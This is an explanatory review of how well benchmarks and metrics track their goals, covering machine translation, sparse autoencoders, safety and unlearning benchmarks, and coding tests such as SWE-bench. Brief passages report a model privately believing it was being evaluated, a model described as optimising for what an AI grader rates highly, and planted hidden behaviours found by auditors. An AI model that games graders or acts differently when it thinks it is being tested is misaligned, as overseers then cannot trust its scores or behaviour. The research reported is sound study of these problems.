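Human scores can also be unreliable. Among the 39 annotators for English to Chinese, the average correlation between pairs of annotators was only 0.23. Judges of the Serbian translations left some non-existent words unmarked, marked some correct passages as errors, and penalised four systems for writing in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Professional human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, which may reflect the annotators' tastes as much as the translators' work.

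The organisers could not afford to have people judge every entry, so they also used the automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, with eight places reserved for the best constrained systems. For the rest, the AutoRank result became the official one. A system with good translations but poor metric scores could therefore miss the human evaluation. The organisers planned to use human judges again in the next competition, WMT (2026).

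## Do the scores for sparse autoencoders track understanding of a model?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a language model arrives at its output. They study the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). Human judges can read a translation even if they disagree about it, but activations are not readable text. Since about 2023, many researchers have tried to turn these numbers into readable concepts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network.

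Neurons are the individual units in a layer, and the simplest approach is to find out what makes each one active. This is difficult when a single neuron responds to unrelated things, as one famous neuron in an early image model did to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, describes superposition this way. If the hypothesis is correct, researchers have to separate the features before they can interpret them.

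### From activations to latents

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

The encoder takes the activations *x* for one token and computes a much longer list of numbers, *h*, called latents. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent has a direction, stored as a column of $W_D$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activations. One recent study used 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations per token at each layer.

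Training adjusts both parts to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a constant *λ*, and it pushes most latents to zero. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the number of latents active on a token, and prefer values between about 20 and 200. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* largest latents.

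After training, a researcher collects the texts that activate a latent most strongly and uses them to name it. Early sparse autoencoders had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

Nobody has a list of the features a model really uses, so researchers can't compare an SAE's latents with them. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) explains that researchers instead optimized sparsity and reconstruction, assuming that an SAE that can rebuild the activations from a few latents has probably found the right ones. Researchers therefore judged new SAE designs mainly on reconstruction quality at a given L0.

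One measure of reconstruction is the loss recovered. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model continue, and see how much worse it predicts the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2.5, 2.9 and 10.5, the SAE recovers 7.6/8, or 95%. But the 0.4 rise in loss means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than before. The score is still high because zeroing the whole layer raises the loss by much more, 8.

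### Good reconstruction with the wrong latents

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, using a separate latent for every possible input whose direction matches that input's activations. No SAE could score better, but nobody would learn anything from this one because it would just be a list of the activations.

Real SAEs have a milder problem called feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. A text about a dog activates only the first, and a text about a pig activates both. An SAE with one latent for each concept must activate both latents for the pig text, each with the value 1, so the penalty is 2*λ*.

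Now suppose the pig latent's direction points halfway between the two concepts. If the mammal latent is inactive on pigs, the pig latent can reconstruct the pig activations alone, with a value of √2. The reconstruction is still exact, the penalty falls to 1.41*λ* and L0 falls from 2 to 1. The SAE's score has improved, but its mammal latent now represents "mammals except pigs". A researcher who named it "mammal" after reading examples about dogs and horses would see no sign of the exception. Similarly, a latent for words that start with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

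In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them at a time. Some features occurred much more often than others, as seems to happen in real models. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and the correct sparsity.

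All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. So the reconstruction scores did not separate the best SAE from three much worse ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, so the task was not impossible. Another design, BatchTopK, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features but still had a respectable reconstruction score.

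### SAEBench and the Matryoshka design

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to compare SAEs on more than reconstruction. They trained over 200 SAEs on two language models, covering seven designs and widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. They scored them on eight metrics, including loss recovered and a measure of absorption. For automated interpretability, an LLM reads texts that activate a latent, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Sparse probing measures how well a simple classifier can detect a known concept, such as positive sentiment, from only a few latents. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact but not others, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

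Two of the metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), were new. For SCR, researchers train a classifier on data in which two attributes are correlated, such as profession and gender. They then set the latents most closely tied to gender to zero and measure how much of the classifier's bias disappears. For TPP, they zero the latents for one class, such as one profession, and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. The eighth metric measures how well an SAE can help remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

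The Matryoshka design contains nested sets of latents of increasing size and trains each set to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest set may have no room for a pig latent, so its mammal latent has to cover pigs too. Among SAEs with an L0 below 100, BatchTopK was the best of the seven designs on reconstruction and Matryoshka was fifth. But over the range of sparsities that researchers normally use, Matryoshka was best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP.

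Adding latents to an SAE generally improved its scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability, whatever the design. It also made absorption worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores generally improved with more latents for Matryoshka but got worse for most other designs.

Matryoshka's lead may not hold for all models. It had no advantage on SCR with Pythia-160M, which is much smaller than Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work.

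### Scoring SAEs on random networks

A metric of understanding should give a lower score when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (transformers are the type of network behind LLMs), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had an LLM describe a random sample of 100 latents from each SAE. The LLM was then given texts with some words marked and used the descriptions to judge whether the right words were marked.

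For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. But the test could detect pure noise. When the researchers gave the model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated, the LLM did little better than guessing. In small models, the trained version also scored clearly higher than the randomised ones.

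Most latents in the SAEs from random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. An LLM can describe such a latent accurately ("the word *however*") and predict well when it activates, so its high score is a correct measure of readability. But the latent reflects the input text rather than anything the network has learned. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. This change did not occur in random networks. Heap and colleagues argue that the usual scores do not capture this difference. They also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

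Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a third, the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These are the headline results for Gemma-2-2B:

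| Metric | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. However, their soft-frozen SAE still has room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Such an SAE may have learned a good deal, so the fully frozen versions are a stricter test.

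### Simple methods that beat SAEs

Researchers can also judge SAEs by whether they help with practical tasks. Several groups tried this in 2025, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) summarises the results. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect concepts from a model's activations. Classifiers that used SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data.

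AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, compared methods of steering, which means changing a model's activations or instructions so that it writes about a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than using SAE latents, and so did using the difference between the model's average activations on texts with the concept and on texts without it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found much the same in a safety-related detection task and announced in 2025 that it would give SAE research a lower priority. By December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

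SAEBench had already reported that simple methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks. But researchers can only use these simpler methods once they know which concept they want to study. SAEs are appealing partly because they might reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, and comparing methods on known concepts cannot test that.

Researchers who want to steer models with SAEs also need to know whether the more interpretable ones steer better. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how interpretable each SAE was and how well it steered. To steer a model towards cake, for example, they would add the direction of a "cake" latent to its activations, and an LLM would judge whether the answer mentioned cake, followed the instructions and read fluently.

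The Kendall rank correlation between interpretability and steering was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs and seemed to disappear among the densest.

The choice of latents made more difference. Latents chosen because they strongly changed how confident the model was about its next token steered about 53% better than those chosen by the best earlier method. When these latents were used, the correlation across SAEs between interpretability and steering performance fell to about zero. Choosing good latents may also have narrowed the differences between SAEs, which would itself lower the correlation.

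### Auditing the replacement metrics

Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its metrics in May 2026. One of them, added later, extends sparse probing from 5 datasets to 113. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to measure noise. Chanin also scored other SAEs repeatedly during training to see whether their scores improved and whether the metrics could tell the SAEs apart. A third test used artificial data with known features.

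The first test gives the smallest difference between two single runs that a researcher can trust:

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Difference as a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (overall score) | 0.706 | 0.004 | 1% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | 1% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 2% |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% |
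| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | 18% |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | 25% |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 | 88% |

With TPP at 50 latents, one SAE would need to score almost twice as high as another before we could tell them apart from a single run. Even with one-latent probing, a difference as small as the 0.03 between trained and restricted SAEs could be noise in a single run.

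For the training test, Chanin tracked four quite different SAEs over 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At the usual setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs more cleanly than any of the newer metrics.

Chanin then trained four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in a single setting, each with three random seeds. Researchers usually need to choose between variants this similar. Of 34 scores, only seven differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of those measured reconstruction, two came from probing on 113 datasets, and one came from RAVEL. On several of the others, including SCR at 10 latents, a different variant scored best with each seed. The metrics also ranked these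 variants almost independently of one another, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four dissimilar SAEs.

The third test used artificial activations generated by *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). The data have 16,384 known features, some of which can occur only when a broader one does, as a pig feature would require a mammal feature. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the data and measured how closely their directions matched the true ones. In sparse-probing tasks about features the SAEs had room for, the rank correlation between scores and this match was between 0.48 and 0.87. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 when it removed 10 latents but −0.64 when it removed 500, so at that setting SAEs that matched the true directions more closely tended to score worse.

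Chanin also constructed a perfect SAE, with the true features as its directions and the correct latent values. SCR at 10 latents ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, probably because a perfect SAE represents the unwanted concept in one latent, so removing nine others only does damage, whereas a worse SAE may spread the concept over several. TPP at its usual setting had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs matched the true features. It did better on features that the SAEs had no room to represent, where a high score should have meant nothing.

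Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, which would remove two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka had outscored other SAEs. However, SAEBench used 20 latents for its main SCR comparison, a setting between the best and worst that Chanin tested. Matryoshka still leads on RAVEL and sparse probing, and Chanin's audit did not cover absorption.

Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable metric overall, but it separated variants of one design poorly. Ordinary sparse probing is also close to saturation on the artificial data. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, while the SAEs' match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not test automated interpretability or RAVEL on artificial data because both need real language.

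### Drift, or weak validity from the start?

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that training for sparsity and reconstruction produced readable latents. The original ReLU SAE ranked last on the old score, loss recovered, and that ranking was correct by most measures, since every other design also beat it on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP.

Reconstruction can also work well as a training target when the bottleneck is a text description instead of sparse latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one LLM to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The training rewarded only accurate reconstruction, yet the descriptions became more informative as it continued. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed,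 without saying so, that it was being evaluated. People can read these descriptions directly, whereas someone still has to name an SAE's latents.

Most of the evidence against the SAE scores points to weak construct validity from the start. Absorption follows from the loss function, as the pig example shows, and would occur even if nobody had competed on the score. Researchers ran some early checks, but under easier conditions. According to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier tests on artificial data typically used about twice as many latents as dimensions, while SAEs in practice use 32 to 256 times as many. A 2023 study of a one-layer transformer found that automated interpretability distinguished a trained network from a random one. Heap and colleagues found the same in small models, but the difference between trained and random networks narrowed in larger ones. This is another validation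 gap, because researchers had relied on the scores well outside the range where they had tested them.

The results on width come closest to showing drift. Widening an ordinary SAE to improve its reconstruction usually increases absorption too, so the reconstruction score can rise while the latents become less trustworthy. But SAEBench compared all its SAEs at about the same time. Showing drift would require measuring how well reconstruction agreed with the goal among SAEs from 2023 and again among recent ones, and nobody has an agreed measure of the goal for real models.

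### Were the neurons readable all along?

Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on whether researchers needed SAEs. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description of its computation as SAE latents do. If neurons are also readable, researchers should have used them as the baseline for SAEs to beat.

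*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that neural networks are already mostly clean. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that in one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

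Better tools and newer models explain part of the change, as does a broader idea of what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might miss the connection and call these unrelated. Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on whether such cases count as one job and on how many weak activations are included. Cammarata also calls the whole argument a working hypothesis and warns against optimizing a single "cleanliness" score.

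A companion study has firmer numbers for another model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

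*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Large models therefore look easier to read if the measure is the share of neurons needed, but harder if it is the number.

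Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, used another definition in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it active. One neuron is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the Gospels. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's 90%, because it doesn't count neurons that add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

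These studies rely on many of the same proxies as the SAE literature, including sparsity, the rise in prediction loss and descriptions scored by an LLM. They also affect how far Chanin's third test can be trusted. SynthSAEBench builds its activations from many overlapping features because, under the superposition hypothesis, real models do the same. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, a metric could pass on the artificial data and still be wrong for a real model.

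Practical tests avoid some of this dispute. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. Anthropic's main interpretability team has also moved towards practical work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team used to aim mainly at decomposing models completely and now gives more attention to catching and explaining misbehaviour, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Shone and Dunlap tried this on a small scale, using neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. The researchers know what they planted,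 so they can check whether the auditor has found it.

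## What do safety, unlearning and coding-agent benchmarks measure as models improve?

Nobody knows in advance what is wrong with an ordinary model, so developers judge its safety by benchmarks. Scores on many of these benchmarks rise with each new generation of models, which may mean that the models are safer or only that they are better at answering test questions.

### Safety scores and general capability

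In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these two explanations apart. Their goal is progress on safety beyond what a larger or better-trained model brings anyway. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They first needed a number for general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differ most:

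$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j\,z_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j^2 = 1$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and $C_i$ is its capability score. If there were only two benchmarks and they correlated positively, both weights would be 1/√2. A model 1 standard deviation above average on the first and 0.6 above on the second would then have a capability score of 1.6/√2, or about 1.1. With all 12 benchmarks, the capability score accounted for 71% of the variance, because a model that is good at one benchmark is usually good at the others.

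Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and correlated the two rankings. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
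|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer, as judged by an LLM | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safety training | −0.31 |
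| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study mostly tracked capability, and it was hard to tell which ones from their names. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, which takes knowledge, rather than whether it behaves well. More capable models did worse on two tests of behaviour and were noticeably more inclined to agree with the user.

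Even two metrics for the same property can differ. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. A common metric, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. For answers given with confidence *c*, of which a share *a* are right, it equals

$$(a - c)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

The Brier score's first term measures miscalibration, but its second depends only on accuracy. A model whose stated confidence is 60% and that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model whose stated confidence is 80% but that is right 90% of the time is less well calibrated, yet it gets a better score of 0.10. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a metric based on the first term alone. Ren and colleagues think the Brier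 score may still suit comparisons of calibration methods on a single model. Other researchers gave similar advice about FID and BLEU.

Some benchmarks may have drifted as models improved. Scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image classifiers found hard, now correlate with ordinary ImageNet accuracy at 0.98. Ren and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-A captured a distinct property in earlier models, but they did not measure the correlation among those models.

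Developers can also misuse a correctly described benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes ambiguous questions, where a biased model may fall back on a stereotype, and control questions, where the text gives the answer. Scores on the control questions have a 0.77 correlation with capability. The BBQ paper presents these questions as a control, but Google DeepMind reported the scores on them as a safety result.

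A benchmark can still be valid if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more should repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits its users. TruthfulQA scores may therefore rise with capability because truthfulness does. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve this way, but they argue that safety researchers should leave those properties to general capability gains and work on problems that those gains won't solve. They also point out that more capable models know more about weapons, so the total risk may not fall.

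This reply is about how researchers should spend their time, and the correlations are good evidence for that decision. They are weaker evidence about construct validity, because a useless benchmark that scored models by tossing a coin would also have no correlation with capability.

The figures are also less precise than they look. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, had a correlation of 0.62. Even if the 26 models were independent, a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8 could easily produce that result. Models from the same family are not independent, so the range is probably wider. The sample also dates from 2024, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations again as training methods change.

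A model can behave well in the situations a safety benchmark covers and still misjudge what its user wants elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the analysis firm SemiAnalysis on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6%, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz nevertheless found the model "pretty misaligned" and very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. That is one reviewer's impression, but it doesn't contradict the score.

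### Forgetting on request

Unlike the other benchmarks in the table, WMDP (last row) has a score that developers can't raise by making a model more capable. They can raise it by unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge, such as hazardous biology or somebody's private data, from a trained model while keeping the rest. But they could also raise it by ruining the model, since a model that guesses at random shows no hazardous knowledge.

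Unlearning benchmarks test a model on a forget set, with questions about material it should lose, and a retain set, with questions about material it should keep. With four-choice questions, a successful method lowers the forget score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing, without changing the retain score. Both scores are proxies for a stricter goal, a model that behaves as if it had never seen the material it was meant to lose. Developers could produce such a model by retraining from scratch without that material, but this is usually too expensive for a large model.

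In *Position* (2024), Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes to the questions in several popular benchmarks and found that the original versions had overstated how well unlearning methods worked. Some models still had knowledge that had seemed gone, and others had lost far more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep than the original benchmarks had shown. The results were especially sensitive to changes that linked material to be forgotten with material to be kept, even loosely.

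Suppose, for example, that a method makes a model give a useless answer whenever a prompt mentions the unwanted topic. All the forget questions and none of the retain questions mention the topic, so both scores are excellent. But when a prompt contains one question of each kind, the model gives a useless answer to both, although a model that had never seen the unwanted material could still answer the retain question. The original benchmark tested the two kinds of question separately, so this method got the same scores as real forgetting would have.

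Thaker and colleagues say the problem comes from features that many unlearning benchmarks share, so they do not want to discredit any particular method or benchmark. They also found that benchmarks often don't make clear exactly what the model should forget. Developers can then easily produce methods that work on the test questions and little else.

The metrics also need testing. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) brings the field's scattered benchmarks, methods and metrics into one framework and compares 8 unlearning methods on 10 metrics. It also calls for "meta-evaluation", or evaluating the metrics themselves.

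Unlike with summaries or SAEs, researchers studying unlearning can create models whose true state they know. They can train one group of models on a body of text and another group without it, then check whether a metric separates the two. Researchers should not use a metric that fails this test to choose the best unlearning method. Passing is only a first step, because an unlearned model may resemble neither group. SAEBench's test of removing hazardous knowledge, mentioned earlier, faces the same difficulty. To help researchers check metrics, *OpenUnlearning* released all the models it evaluated.

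### When passing the tests counts as success

Coding seems to have better ground truth, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. When users report a fault (an "issue"), a contributor can propose a fix (a "pull request"). The project's maintainers review the fix and decide whether to merge it into the code.

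For each problem, the model gets the text of an old issue and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a patch, which is then checked with two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so a failure means the patch has broken something else. The model earns the point only if every test passes.

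For coding agents, the goal is software that people can use and maintain, and the proxy is the share of issues on which all the tests pass. The tests usually came from the pull request that fixed the issue. Whoever wrote them wanted to check that fix and had no reason to allow for every other correct one.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard benchmark in announcements of new models. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress. It chose the 138 problems that its model o3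 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer had chosen, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features beyond those described in the issue. One pull request had fixed three issues, but the model was given a description of only one and had to pass the tests for all three.

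About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If none of them can be solved without prior knowledge of the fixes, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, so a record of 80.9% was already close to the limit. Some models did have that knowledge, because the projects are public and some of the fixes were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for about six percentage points of its score.

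Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

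If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken ones. Broken tasks can be too easy as well as too hard. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Faulty tests can therefore raise or lower a score, and the total doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Would the maintainers accept the patch?

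A patch can pass well-written tests and still not be something the project wants. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues, without being told whether a patch came from a person or a model.

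The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure as the human baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a rate of 34% has an adjusted score of 50%.

The models' adjusted acceptance scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference is 35 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some rejections were about style or a project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch passed every test but broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

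The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human contributors can usually respond to comments and try again. It also helped them, because METR told the maintainers not to mind if a patch came without its own tests. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so today's models may do better.

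An earlier METR study tested only one model on 18 much larger tasks, whose human fixes averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR's own staff reviewed four patches that passed the tests, and none was ready to merge. Four patches are too few for a useful estimate of the acceptance rate, since a true rate of up to about 50% could plausibly produce the same result.

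The 2026 study also offers a rare chance to look for drift, because it covers models released over more than a year. Maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is well established, but it may not be widening. Much of it probably existed from the start, because the tests never covered style or readability.

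METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often the tests reject valid patches look different but may be compatible. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are more common among those. One issue in 27 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, above the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies for the whole benchmark.

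The test scores had already led people to expect too much. In early 2025, when the best models solved 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised METR and other experts. The low acceptance rate makes the slowdown a little less surprising, because somebody has to repair or reject the patches that aren't good enough.

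### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Test results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced turn-based puzzle games that measure how efficiently an agent learns something new. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn unknown environments, there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for competitions.

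The scoring compares the agent with people who are new to the game. If a typical person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is

$$\min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person on a level scores 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. An efficient level can score up to 115%, which can make up for a slightly wasteful one. An agent with a perfect total may therefore still have needed more actions than people did on some levels.

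ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tests every model in the same standard harness, which carries over only the model's own notes from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

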